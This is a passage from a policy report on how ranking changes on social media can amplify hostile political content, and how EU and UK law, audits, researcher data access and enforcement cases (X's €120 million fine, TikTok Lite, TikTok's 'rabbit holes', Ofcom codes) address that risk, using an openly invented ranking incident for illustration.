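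| Unresolved | Attacks made up 26% of posts on a fixed panel of 60 party pages in the week after the rollback, up from 22% before the release. News events may explain part of the rise |
| Disclosure | Regulator: 20 March. Public summary: 2 April |
| Next steps | Report A and B separately in every test (ranking lead, 15 April). Repeat the count of party posts (research lead, 19 June) |

The number of additional views assumes that each user sees 80 posts a day:

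6.2 million users × 80 posts × 0.021 × 17 days ≈ 177 million

This figure is too high because the classifier wrongly labelled some posts hostile. If 71% to 84% of the additional posts it labelled hostile were in fact hostile, the figure falls to between 126 million and 149 million, not counting any hostile posts it missed. The public summary should give this range as well as the first figure.

The "not known" entry prevents a common misreading. A journalist who sees "177 million hostile views" could easily write that the platform made two countries more polarized, when the company has no data on whether it did. Publishing the increase alongside the holdout's level also shows readers that most of the hostile posts would have appeared under the previous release.

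### What an auditor should test

An incident report contains only what the company has noticed and chosen to include. In the yearly audit under Article 37 of the DSA, an independent auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each of the platform's obligations, including those on systemic risk. The platform then has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. Rules published in 2024 define an audit test to include experiments and other checks of algorithmic systems, so auditors can do more than review documents.

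Facebook's demotion failure shows why auditors shouldn't rely on a company's documents alone. An auditor who read Facebook's would have learned that it had a policy of demoting repeat offenders, a team responsible for the policy and a system for carrying it out. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to check what happened to the posts.

One approach is to draw a random sample of posts that the platform should have demoted and look up how the ranking system treated each one. If the demotion fails for 5% of such posts, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure:

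1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

The sample must also cover enough dates, because Facebook's fault came and went. If it was active for 70 days in a year, an auditor who tested one random day would have had a 19% chance of picking a day when the fault was active. With 12 random days, the chance of including at least one such day would have been about 92%. These calculations don't apply if the company chooses the days.

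When a ranking change is disputed, the auditor should recalculate the company's result from the raw logs, comparing the new version with the holdout in each high-risk country. People who speak the local languages should label a fresh sample of posts without knowing which version showed each one. The auditor should also check the company's record of ranking changes against the risk assessments it made before each release. If the company raised the weight of replies before an election and has no assessment from that time, the auditor should ask who decided the change didn't need one.

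### What the audits have found

Platforms have now published three rounds of audits and risk assessments. The 2026 reports came out by the start of December, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a public library where people can search them with an AI assistant and find the original pages. The next rounds will cover more services, because in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to those under the strictest duties (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

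KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the opinions on 23 services in the 2025 round. KPMG is one of the firms that carry out these audits, so it has an interest in how they look. It found that 79% of opinions on individual obligations were positive, up from 72% a year earlier, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The results were weaker for systemic risk:

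| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |

Auditors were much more comfortable confirming that documents existed than judging the quality of a risk assessment. In their comments, they often asked for better records of how companies assess new products and functions, which is when a company would need to catch a bad ranking change.

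None of the audit opinions on the DSA's rules for recommender systems were negative in 2025, compared with 13–25% the year before. These rules require a platform to explain the main factors in its ranking and to offer users some choice, so a platform can comply and still rank hostile posts highly. KPMG also found that many services gave too little detail about how they weight the factors.

The overall opinions are hard to compare. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, which normally takes only one failed obligation. X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation, but its auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Open investigations led the auditors of Facebook and Instagram to give no overall opinion instead.

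### Missing benchmarks and withheld opinions

In its 2024 audit of TikTok, KPMG said it lacked the information to form an opinion on how the company manages systemic risk. The Commission had opened proceedings against TikTok, and Albert reports that KPMG said it would need documents "explaining the reasons for and/or benchmarks/criteria underlying the formal proceedings". The public therefore had no independent opinion on TikTok's risk management just as the Commission opened another investigation, into the company's handling of the Romanian presidential election.

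Other firms do the same. In a later essay for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviews the first 19 audits, 17 of which came from EY, Deloitte and KPMG. An industry group that all three belong to says auditors should often withhold a conclusion on any obligation the Commission is investigating. Auditors did this for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. They also risk legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. But withholding a conclusion leaves no audit finding where a regulator already suspects a problem, and a court challenge could prolong that for years.

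X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave the only negative opinions on systemic risk in that round, even though X was under investigation. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but couldn't produce the document. FTI also faulted X for treating its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" purely as a safeguard. The policy leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread, so X should have assessed whether it also increased some risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its opinion on the obligations under investigation.

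X was entitled to change auditors, and FTI might have misread a vague law. But a company that can replace its only critical auditor with a more cautious one has little reason to fear the audit.

Albert's broader criticism is that nobody has told auditors what good risk management looks like. In three first-round audits, the auditors recommended clearer rules about when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of them said that a particular launch should have had one, because they would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact", the DSA's threshold for requiring an assessment. Most auditors therefore checked whether a company had followed its own procedures, which the company can write to be easy to follow.

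A numerical limit on hostile posts would be a poor solution because countries differ in how people argue, classifiers make mistakes, and the limit would put pressure on platforms to suppress lawful criticism. Benchmarks for measurement would avoid most of these problems. The Commission could require every major ranking change to have a holdout, separate results for high-risk countries, a classifier checked by local speakers and an alarm threshold set in advance. Auditors could test all of these without deciding how much anger a democracy should tolerate.

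### How researchers get data under Article 40

Researchers can study questions that auditors haven't asked and publish results a company would prefer to keep private. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two routes to a very large platform's data. Paragraph 12 requires the platform to give qualified researchers prompt access to data already public on its service. Paragraph 4, in use since October 2025, lets researchers apply for internal data through a national regulator called a digital services coordinator.

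Researchers applying for internal data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based decides whether to approve the request. It also sets the technical, legal and organisational terms of access, as Stieffatre explains in *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. A platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

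Access to internal data could fill the largest gap in research on ranking changes. The rules give A/B test results and data about recommendations as examples of what researchers may request. A team investigating the invented incident in countries A and B could ask for the original test results and daily counts of hostile posts seen by the holdout group and by everyone else. It wouldn't need names or private messages, which would make the request easier to justify. But if the company never kept a holdout group, researchers couldn't make this comparison even with a legal right to the company's data.

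Most published experience is with the older route, for public data, and much of it is discouraging. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of the tools that Meta and TikTok offer researchers. Automated accounts recorded everything the platforms sent to users' devices in Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. The researchers then tried to retrieve the same posts through the official tools.

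Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts the accounts had seen. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the rules, and the rate for political posts was about twice as high. Some of the posts that became unavailable had already reached millions of views. TikTok's tool provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sent with each post, and Instagram's provided 100 of 236. The missing information included moderation labels and flags showing that the platform had demoted a post, so outsiders couldn't use these tools to check directly whether demotions were working.

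Missing posts can also hide a rise in hostile content. Suppose one team records live feeds and finds that 16 of every 100 posts users see are hostile. A ranking change then raises that number to 20. By the time a second team downloads the newer feeds, 40% of the hostile posts and 20% of the others have disappeared. The second team finds 12 hostile posts and 64 others, a hostile share of 15.8%, and concludes that nothing has changed.

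### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its archive of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It also found that X had obstructed researchers seeking public data, and €40 million of the fine was for this breach. None of the three findings concerned how X ranks posts, so the fine is not evidence that its feed amplifies polarizing content.

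The decision became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted copy. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes its findings on how X treated researchers. For the first five months of the duty, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. X mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to answer applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

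X also rejected applications on grounds that the Commission found unlawful. It turned away researchers outside the EU, although the law requires only that their work help people understand risks in the EU. It rejected studies of how people misuse the platform because they did not examine X's own design. Its terms banned automated collection of public posts, known as scraping. X argued that it needed to protect confidentiality, but it sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month.

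In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its advertising archive and researcher access. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping it. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, and must then submit an independent audit and follow any recommendations. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* notes that X may face periodic penalty payments if it doesn't comply with the decision.

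The plan should make it easier for researchers to get approved, but X promised only "appropriate volumes of data", and Bekavac and Palmieri point out that nobody has defined that phrase. X could approve every applicant and still leave small accounts, deleted posts and demotion flags out of the data. It could also block scrapers by technical means, even with the ban on scraping removed from its terms. Bekavac and Palmieri suggest that the auditor compare the data X supplies with what users actually see, as they did for Instagram and TikTok, which would be a much better test than checking that X has an application form.

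X is meanwhile trying to have the whole decision annulled. On 16 February 2026, X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings filed three appeals at the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The appeals don't by themselves suspend X's duty to comply. xAI Holdings makes eight arguments, set out in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), and several concern who can be held liable. The company says the Commission was wrong to treat it, Musk and X as a single economic unit, and denied it a fair chance to defend itself. It also argues that the Commission read far more into the duty to give researchers public data than the law contains.

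In September, the United States asked to join the case on X's side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses the Commission of overreach against American companies and objects in particular to its pursuit of Musk as a private individual and of his unrelated businesses. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

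The court's reasons will matter more to researchers than whether X gets its money back. If the court decides only that the Commission fined the wrong people or made procedural errors, the Commission could still apply its reading of Article 40 to other platforms. If the court accepts the argument about data access, every very large platform could adopt some of the restrictions that X used, which would make it harder for outside researchers to check their feeds.

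## What European Union law requires and how it has been enforced

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to find and reduce the risks their ranking creates. Its rules on audits and researcher access help outsiders check how a platform handles those risks. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, starting four months after the European Commission notifies a company that it has designated its service as very large.

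To illustrate the duties, suppose that countries A and B in the model incident report are EU members. Release 41 raised the reply weight from 5 to 8, and hostile posts in those countries rose from 10.0 to 12.1 per 100.

### Assessing and reducing the risk

Article 34, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), requires a platform to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on them. The platform must consider the severity and probability of each risk, and how the design of its recommender system affects it. It must also account for regional and linguistic differences, so the single worldwide average that hid the problem with release 41 would be a poor basis for an assessment.

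The law doesn't define "critical impact", and a company could argue that a new reply weight merely adjusts an existing function. On that reading, a new weight that changes what millions of people see would not need an assessment, even though a new button might. This reading seems hard to defend, since recommender design comes first in Article 34's list of factors to consider. But a full assessment of every small adjustment would be impractical for a company that changes its weights every few weeks.

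The company could write down in advance which changes need an assessment. The list might include any change that alters a main weight by more than half relative to the others, raises exposure to hostile posts by 5% in any member state during testing, or takes effect within three months of a national election. Release 41 raised the reply weight by 60%, so the first criterion would have required an assessment even though the A/B test did not detect the rise in hostile posts. These thresholds are matters of judgement, and a regulator could disagree with them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), the group of national regulators, points out that platforms must publish their pre-release assessments along with the yearly ones, so the public should eventually be able to judge the thresholds too.

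Once a platform has identified a risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce it. Its examples include testing and adapting the recommender system, so a rollback, a demotion or a new ranking objective could qualify. The platform must also consider how its response affects fundamental rights. Demoting all political posts because insults had increased would therefore be hard to justify if restoring one ranking weight to its earlier value would work as well.

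To show that a measure is effective, the company needs to measure the risk before and after introducing it. It can't simply copy what other platforms do. The Board's yearly report describes many measures already in use, but it doesn't endorse any as good practice and is not guidance on how to comply.

### Explaining the ranking and offering another feed

Article 27 applies to smaller online platforms as well as very large ones. Their terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The article doesn't mention numerical weights, so a platform might comply by writing that its feed favours posts likely to start a conversation, without disclosing whether a reply counts five or 50 times as much as a like. But if a release changes which criteria matter most,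 the company has to update its explanation.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. If a platform offers several versions, users must be able to switch between them directly from the feed at any time.

The version without profiling doesn't have to be the default, and it can still promote hostile posts. A chronological feed could qualify, as could a list of the most popular posts in a country. In the simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues, giving extra weight to likes and shares shifted clicks towards more extreme articles even without any increase in personalization. After an incident like release 41, the company should therefore count hostile posts in the version without profiling too.

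### Whether polarization is a systemic risk

Article 34 lists four groups of risks but does not name polarization. The closest is "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security". Some polarizing posts would also fall under other headings. Incitement may be illegal content, for example, and a feed that amplified attacks on a religious minority could affect the right to non-discrimination. A lawful post mocking the other party's voters would probably fall only under civic discourse.

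According to ISD's *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (2026), the category of systemic risk was deliberately left open for interested parties to define over time. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, describes the values that platforms must protect as vaguely defined and contestable. Article 34 doesn't name disinformation, but regulators and researchers now commonly treat it as a systemic risk.

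The DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* argues that ranking content by engagement rewards sensational and emotionally charged narratives, which others can exploit during a close election. It also argues that the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the EU a legal basis for holding platforms to account.

A broad interpretation is also dangerous, because a regulator that pressed platforms to make political debate calmer could end up suppressing protest. Angry argument is part of civic discourse, and Article 34 treats harm to freedom of expression as a separate systemic risk.

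The evidence would also make it hard for a regulator to show that a feed had made Europeans more hostile to their political opponents. Most experiments found little or no effect on affective polarization, and most participants were American. But Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, and civic discourse includes how people argue in public as well as how they feel about each other. If a ranking change doubles the reach of insults or leads parties to publish more attacks, a regulator could call that an effect on civic discourse without measuring anyone's attitudes. It would be even easier to show that the company had never assessed the risk.

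Platforms' own reports have done little to settle the question. In *Beyond Disinformation* (2025), Reich and Calabrese criticised the first round of risk assessments for overlooking real threats to democracy. In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and EPD found no substantive progress on civic discourse and elections in the second round, published in November 2025. Reich and Calabrese work for Liberties and EPD, which are advocacy groups, so the two judgements are not independent. However, the auditors whose opinions KPMG compared were also far less satisfied with platforms' risk assessments than with the platforms' record-keeping.

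### The Commission's tools

The Commission can start gathering evidence before it opens formal proceedings. Its main tools are these:

| Tool | What it allows | Conditions and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents, data and explanations of how the company designs and tests its ranking | Fine of up to 1% of yearly turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
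| Inspection | Enter offices, copy records and question staff about algorithms | Fine of up to 1% for refusing |
| Retention order | Make the company keep relevant documents | Fine of up to 1% for failing to comply |
| Interim measures | Order temporary action before the case ends | Requires urgency, a risk of serious damage to users and initial evidence of a breach |
| Binding commitments | Accept the company's promises and close the case | The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information |
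| Non-compliance decision | Order the company to end the breach, and fine it | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Periodic penalty | Charge the company for each day it fails to comply | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for a breach would be €600 million. A misleading answer about a ranking test could cost it up to €100 million, and failing to comply with a final decision could cost up to about €1.4 million a day. Actual fines may be much lower, because the Commission must consider the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. It can impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that received an alarm like the one for release 41 and ignored it for months would struggle to deny negligence.

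The Commission also has a crisis power that resembles Facebook's break-glass measures. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU, it can require platforms to assess and limit their contribution to the threat, though each platform chooses its own measures. The Commission's decision can last up to three months and be extended by up to three more. An unusually bitter election campaign would not justify using this power unless it also seriously threatened public security.

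### TikTok Lite: a quick result without a ruling

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. TikTok had not sent the Commission a risk assessment before the launch.

On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to order the suspension of the rewards scheme as an interim measure. It was mainly concerned that the scheme could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the scheme two days later, before the Commission issued an order. It then promised to withdraw the scheme permanently from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the promise. The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case.

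The case shows that the Commission can act quickly when a company releases a new feature without an assessment. But TikTok could end the rewards scheme in two countries without changing the rest of its service, and nobody needed an experiment to tell whether the scheme encouraged people to watch more videos. Before ordering a platform to suspend a ranking change, the Commission would need initial evidence that the change broke the law and put users at risk of serious damage, and an increase of two hostile posts per 100 might not be enough.

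Because the case ended with commitments from TikTok, the Commission imposed no fine and never ruled on whether the company had broken the law. It also did not settle how large an effect a feature must have before a company has to assess it in advance. The case therefore gave little guidance to companies considering a change in how much weight their ranking systems give to replies.

### X's recommender: a long investigation

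The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it asked the company for internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes to the system until the end of 2025, unless the investigation finished sooner. Such an order is useful when a company changes its weights often, because investigators may otherwise be unable to work out what a feed was maximising on a given date.

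On 26 January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of how X manages the risks of its recommender system (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extension covers X's switch to a system based on Grok, the AI model developed by its sister company xAI.

A switch like this can change a feed even if the company changes none of the weights. In the earlier calculation with X's weights, the post mocking the other party's voters had a 5% predicted chance of a reply and a score of 0.223. If a new model raised that prediction to 7%, the score would rise to 0.323, because each reply counts 5 points. The new prediction could be more accurate. An investigator who compared only the published weights would see no change. To measure the effect, X would have to show some users the old model's ranking and compare their feeds with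 those of users on the new model.

The Commission opened a separate case on the Grok functions that X had built into its service, mainly over manipulated sexual images of real people. It is examining, among other things, whether X carried out and submitted a risk assessment before deploying those functions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and argues that the law required X to include it. The Commission's case was still pending in early December 2026.

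X would find it harder to leave a Grok-based ranking system out of its risk assessment than to leave out a chatbot, because Article 34 names recommender systems. But the Commission still has to establish how the new system affected users' feeds and whether X assessed it adequately.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The Commission opened its main case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. Almost two years later, it preliminarily found that several features of the app were addictive. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names features including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The proposed remedies included changes to the recommender, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *EU Commission finds platform’s ‘addictive design’ breaches DSA*. The findings were still unpublished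 a month later, Verfassungsblog (2026) noted, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the case depended on ranking.

Digital Journal's *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive design'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission also told Meta to change features designed to keep people on Facebook and Instagram. Changes to ranking may be part of a remedy for compulsive use, but a feed can encourage compulsive use without promoting hostile content.

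The Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 deals more directly with ranking. It concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which watching or liking one kind of video brings a user more and more of the same. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this can harm mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding is about mental health, not political hostility. TikTok can still contest it, and the Commission may change its mind before making a decision.

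Commission officials told journalists that the accusation against TikTok was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media platform. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators, advised by mental health professionals and specialists in system design, obtained internal documents and examined some 20,000 videos. They deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They argued that one video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but hundreds in a row could hurt a vulnerable viewer.

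The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge. The audit by Mosnar and colleagues showed that results from TikTok can depend heavily on the choice of accounts and comparisons.

#### What was wrong with the assessment

The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its ranking might draw people into these sequences, and that its safeguards were inadequate. TikTok's published risk report for 2025 gives an idea of why. It recognises that repeated exposure can harm well-being, but Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that the report rates this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and people comparing themselves with others. TikTok rated the whole category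 medium-high before accounting for its safeguards and medium after.

These ratings don't show how often TikTok recommends similar videos after someone has watched the first one, or whether the videos become more extreme. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up runs of similar videos. Isola notes that the report doesn't disclose how much repetition these models allow. TikTok supported its lower rating after safeguards by citing removals of videos that broke its rules. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works.

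A company could easily make the same mistake with polarizing content. Suppose it deletes 20% more illegal threats after a ranking change, while lawful insults rise from 10 to 15 per 100 posts. A risk report that counted only deletions would show an improvement. Dispersing the insults could also be a misleading remedy, because spreading the same 15 more evenly through the feed would break up runs of insults without reducing the total.

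Companies also have to be careful about how they test safeguards. Martin reports that Bloomberg obtained an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had withheld protections against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. His feed had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the protections would have prevented his death. Ten percent of TikTok's users is far more people than a company needs to measure exposure. In the earlier holdout example, 10,000 people were enough to detect a change of about 0.3 posts per 100. A company should keep such a group as small as possible and end the test once it has a clear answer.

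#### What the Commission wants changed

The Commission has to explain in its preliminary findings which remedies it is considering. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes four examples from the press release, none of which is an order yet: TikTok should rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

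The Commission says that viewing time can currently override a user's request to see less of something. Suppose a video's score is its predicted viewing time in seconds, and each tap on "not interested" subtracts 5 points from similar videos. If a user tends to watch diet videos for 40 seconds and other videos for 15, the diet videos still score 20 after four taps and stay ahead. It takes six taps to push them below the others, and they come back if the taps lose their effect over time. Commission officials said that TikTok's button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

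TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). A spokesperson quoted by Bot Mutiny said that the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works, and that TikTok has a strong safety record and gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok's internal data could help settle part of this dispute, for instance by showing how many similar videos people receive in the days and weeks after they tap "not interested".

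The proposed changes would not necessarily reduce polarizing content. If a platform stopped using viewing time but kept its other signals, its ranking would depend more on likes, comments and shares, and comments put provocative posts ahead under Facebook's 2018 formula. Ranking by explicit preferences would help only partly, since it did not reduce attacks on readers' opponents in the test by Milli and colleagues. Regular testing could reveal such side effects, provided the platform counts hostile posts as well as videos about diets or sadness.

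The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had inspired this rule. The word "solely" could leave a large loophole, because a platform might comply by adding one survey-based signal with a tiny weight. A useful rule would have to specify how much influence the other signals must have, or require the platform to show that those signals change what children see.

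### No decision yet on polarizing content

As of early December 2026, no known DSA decision has been based on a finding that a feed amplified polarizing content. The only non-compliance decision by February 2026, according to Matheson, was the €120 million fine on X, which did not concern ranking. Officials described the November finding against TikTok as the first direct challenge to engagement-based ranking. If that is right, no earlier decision condemned such ranking for favouring hostile posts.

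The open investigation of X's recommender or the proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks in Romania could lead to one. The rabbit-hole case might also help, even though it is about mental health. If the Commission confirms its finding and the EU's courts uphold it, regulators will have a precedent for treating lawful posts as a systemic risk when a ranking system shows people too many of them. Applying that precedent to politics would be harder, because a company could argue that the remedy suppresses political speech.

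Vergnolle asks what the DSA can achieve against more contested harms if the Commission can't enforce it in a case involving images of child sexual abuse. This worry about the Commission's willingness to act is reasonable, but success in that case would be little indication of how the Commission would fare in a dispute over polarizing content, where much of the material is legal and the evidence of harm is weaker.

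A company can't rely on a rollback to end its legal risk. Restoring the old reply weight would stop the extra exposure from release 41, but it wouldn't supply the assessment that the company may have been required to make before the release. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, this period starts when the breach ends, and it restarts each time the Commission takes a formal investigative step. Article 34 requires companies to keep the documents behind a risk assessment for only three years. The investigation of X has already lasted almost three years, so a company that deletes its test results as soon as the law allows could lose the evidence it needs to defend its decisions.

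## Duties and limits in the United Kingdom, the United States and China

Companies often release a ranking change in many countries at once, but the Digital Services Act protects only people in the EU. Like that act, British law requires a risk assessment before a significant change, but the assessment mainly covers illegal posts and posts that could harm children. The United States has no such federal requirement, and its courts have often rejected lawsuits over what a feed recommended. China's regulators have the widest powers to order a change in ranking, and they also use those powers to control political speech.

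### The United Kingdom: assessing a change before release

The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires services that carry users' posts to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content. The assessment must take account of the service's algorithms and how easily, quickly and widely content can spread. A company must carry out a further assessment before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess how the change could expose them to harmful content.

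These duties apply to services of every size, unlike the DSA's rules on systemic risk. The Act doesn't define "significant", so a company could argue that a small adjustment to one weight doesn't qualify. That would be harder to argue for the invented release 41, which raised the reply weight by 60% for all users.

After release, the company must keep its assessment up to date and take proportionate measures against the risks it has found. The Act lists the design of algorithms among the areas these measures may have to cover. If a company finds that its new ranking is spreading illegal threats, and changing the ranking would be a proportionate remedy, it can't rely on deleting the threats one at a time.

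Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. It can demand information, order a company to take specific steps, and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court.

#### Safety metrics in ranking tests

Ofcom also writes codes of practice. The law treats a company that adopts the recommended measures as complying with the duties they cover. A company may use other methods, but it must record how they meet those duties.

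One measure deals directly with tests of ranking changes on real users. It applies to services with a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm, including hate, threats and foreign interference. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft of the combined codes, recommends that the company count three things during each test:

- posts that it finds to be illegal after someone complains
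- how many times each of those posts appeared to users
- how many different people saw each one

The company should compare these figures with those for the existing ranking, and run the test long enough for complaints to arrive. It should keep a log of every version tested, the results and the version it chose, and staff should consult the log before making later changes. An engineer wondering whether a new weight could promote abuse could then check earlier results, and Ofcom could demand the log in an investigation.

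The figures would still miss most polarizing content, because all three could stay flat while lawful insults increased. Relying on complaints can also mislead, because a ranking that shows threats mainly to people who agree with them may draw fewer complaints and look safer than the old one.

The codes also recommend that large services, and those with several kinds of risk, watch for unusual increases in illegal content after release, but they don't ask companies to keep a holdout for this. Ofcom's *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to illegal and harmful content*, which the regulator commissioned, recommended regular evaluations over one-off exercises and considered user surveys as well as A/B tests. A company that followed this advice could detect far more than one that only counted illegal posts.

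#### Planning for a crisis

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services prepare a written plan for crises, and a year later it adopted the proposal with small changes. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have come from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children. A local riot could qualify, but a bitter election campaign would not qualify merely because political posts had become nastier.

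The measure covers large services with a medium risk of hate, threats, terrorism or foreign interference, and services of any size with a high risk. The *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* propose parallel rules, under which companies would choose the indicators of a crisis and update them when they stop being relevant. Once a company decides that a crisis is occurring or likely, it should activate its response team as soon as reasonably practicable. Large services should also give the police a dedicated contact channel.

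Faster moderation decisions will lead to some mistakes. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Ofcom acknowledged there might be more moderation errors but considered the measures proportionate to the danger.

After a crisis, the company should record its main decisions and analyse how well the plan worked. Ofcom can demand this analysis, which could prevent a repeat of the secrecy around Facebook's emergency measures in 2020. The amendments went to Parliament in June 2026. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue such amendments, and they take effect 21 days later.

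#### Lawful posts seen by adults

British law prohibits stirring up hatred on grounds such as race or religion, but political allegiance is not one of them. Calling a tax plan's supporters vermin would normally be legal, and the Act's main safety duties would not require a platform to stop promoting the insult to adults.

After the 2024 Southport attack, in which three girls were killed, false claims about the attacker spread online and riots followed. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee investigated the role of social media and published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* in July 2025. According to a summary of the same title by the law firm Wiggin, the MPs found "major holes" in the online safety regime and blamed business models that reward the spread of dangerous content. They wanted Ofcom to be able to fine platforms that failed to address significant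 harm.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the replies from Ofcom and the government that October. The government says the Act covers misinformation only when it is illegal or harmful to children, which leaves out most of the misinformation adults see. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reported that the MPs renewed their call for reform in May 2026 and that the government resisted it.

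One part of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to lawful posts. The largest services, known as Category 1, must give adults tools to see less of certain content, including abuse and incitement to hatred based on race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment. Section 14 requires them to assess how common such content is, and to assess the effect of a significant change before making it. The section would therefore require an assessment of a release that doubled lawful racist abuse, but not of one that doubled insults between party supporters.

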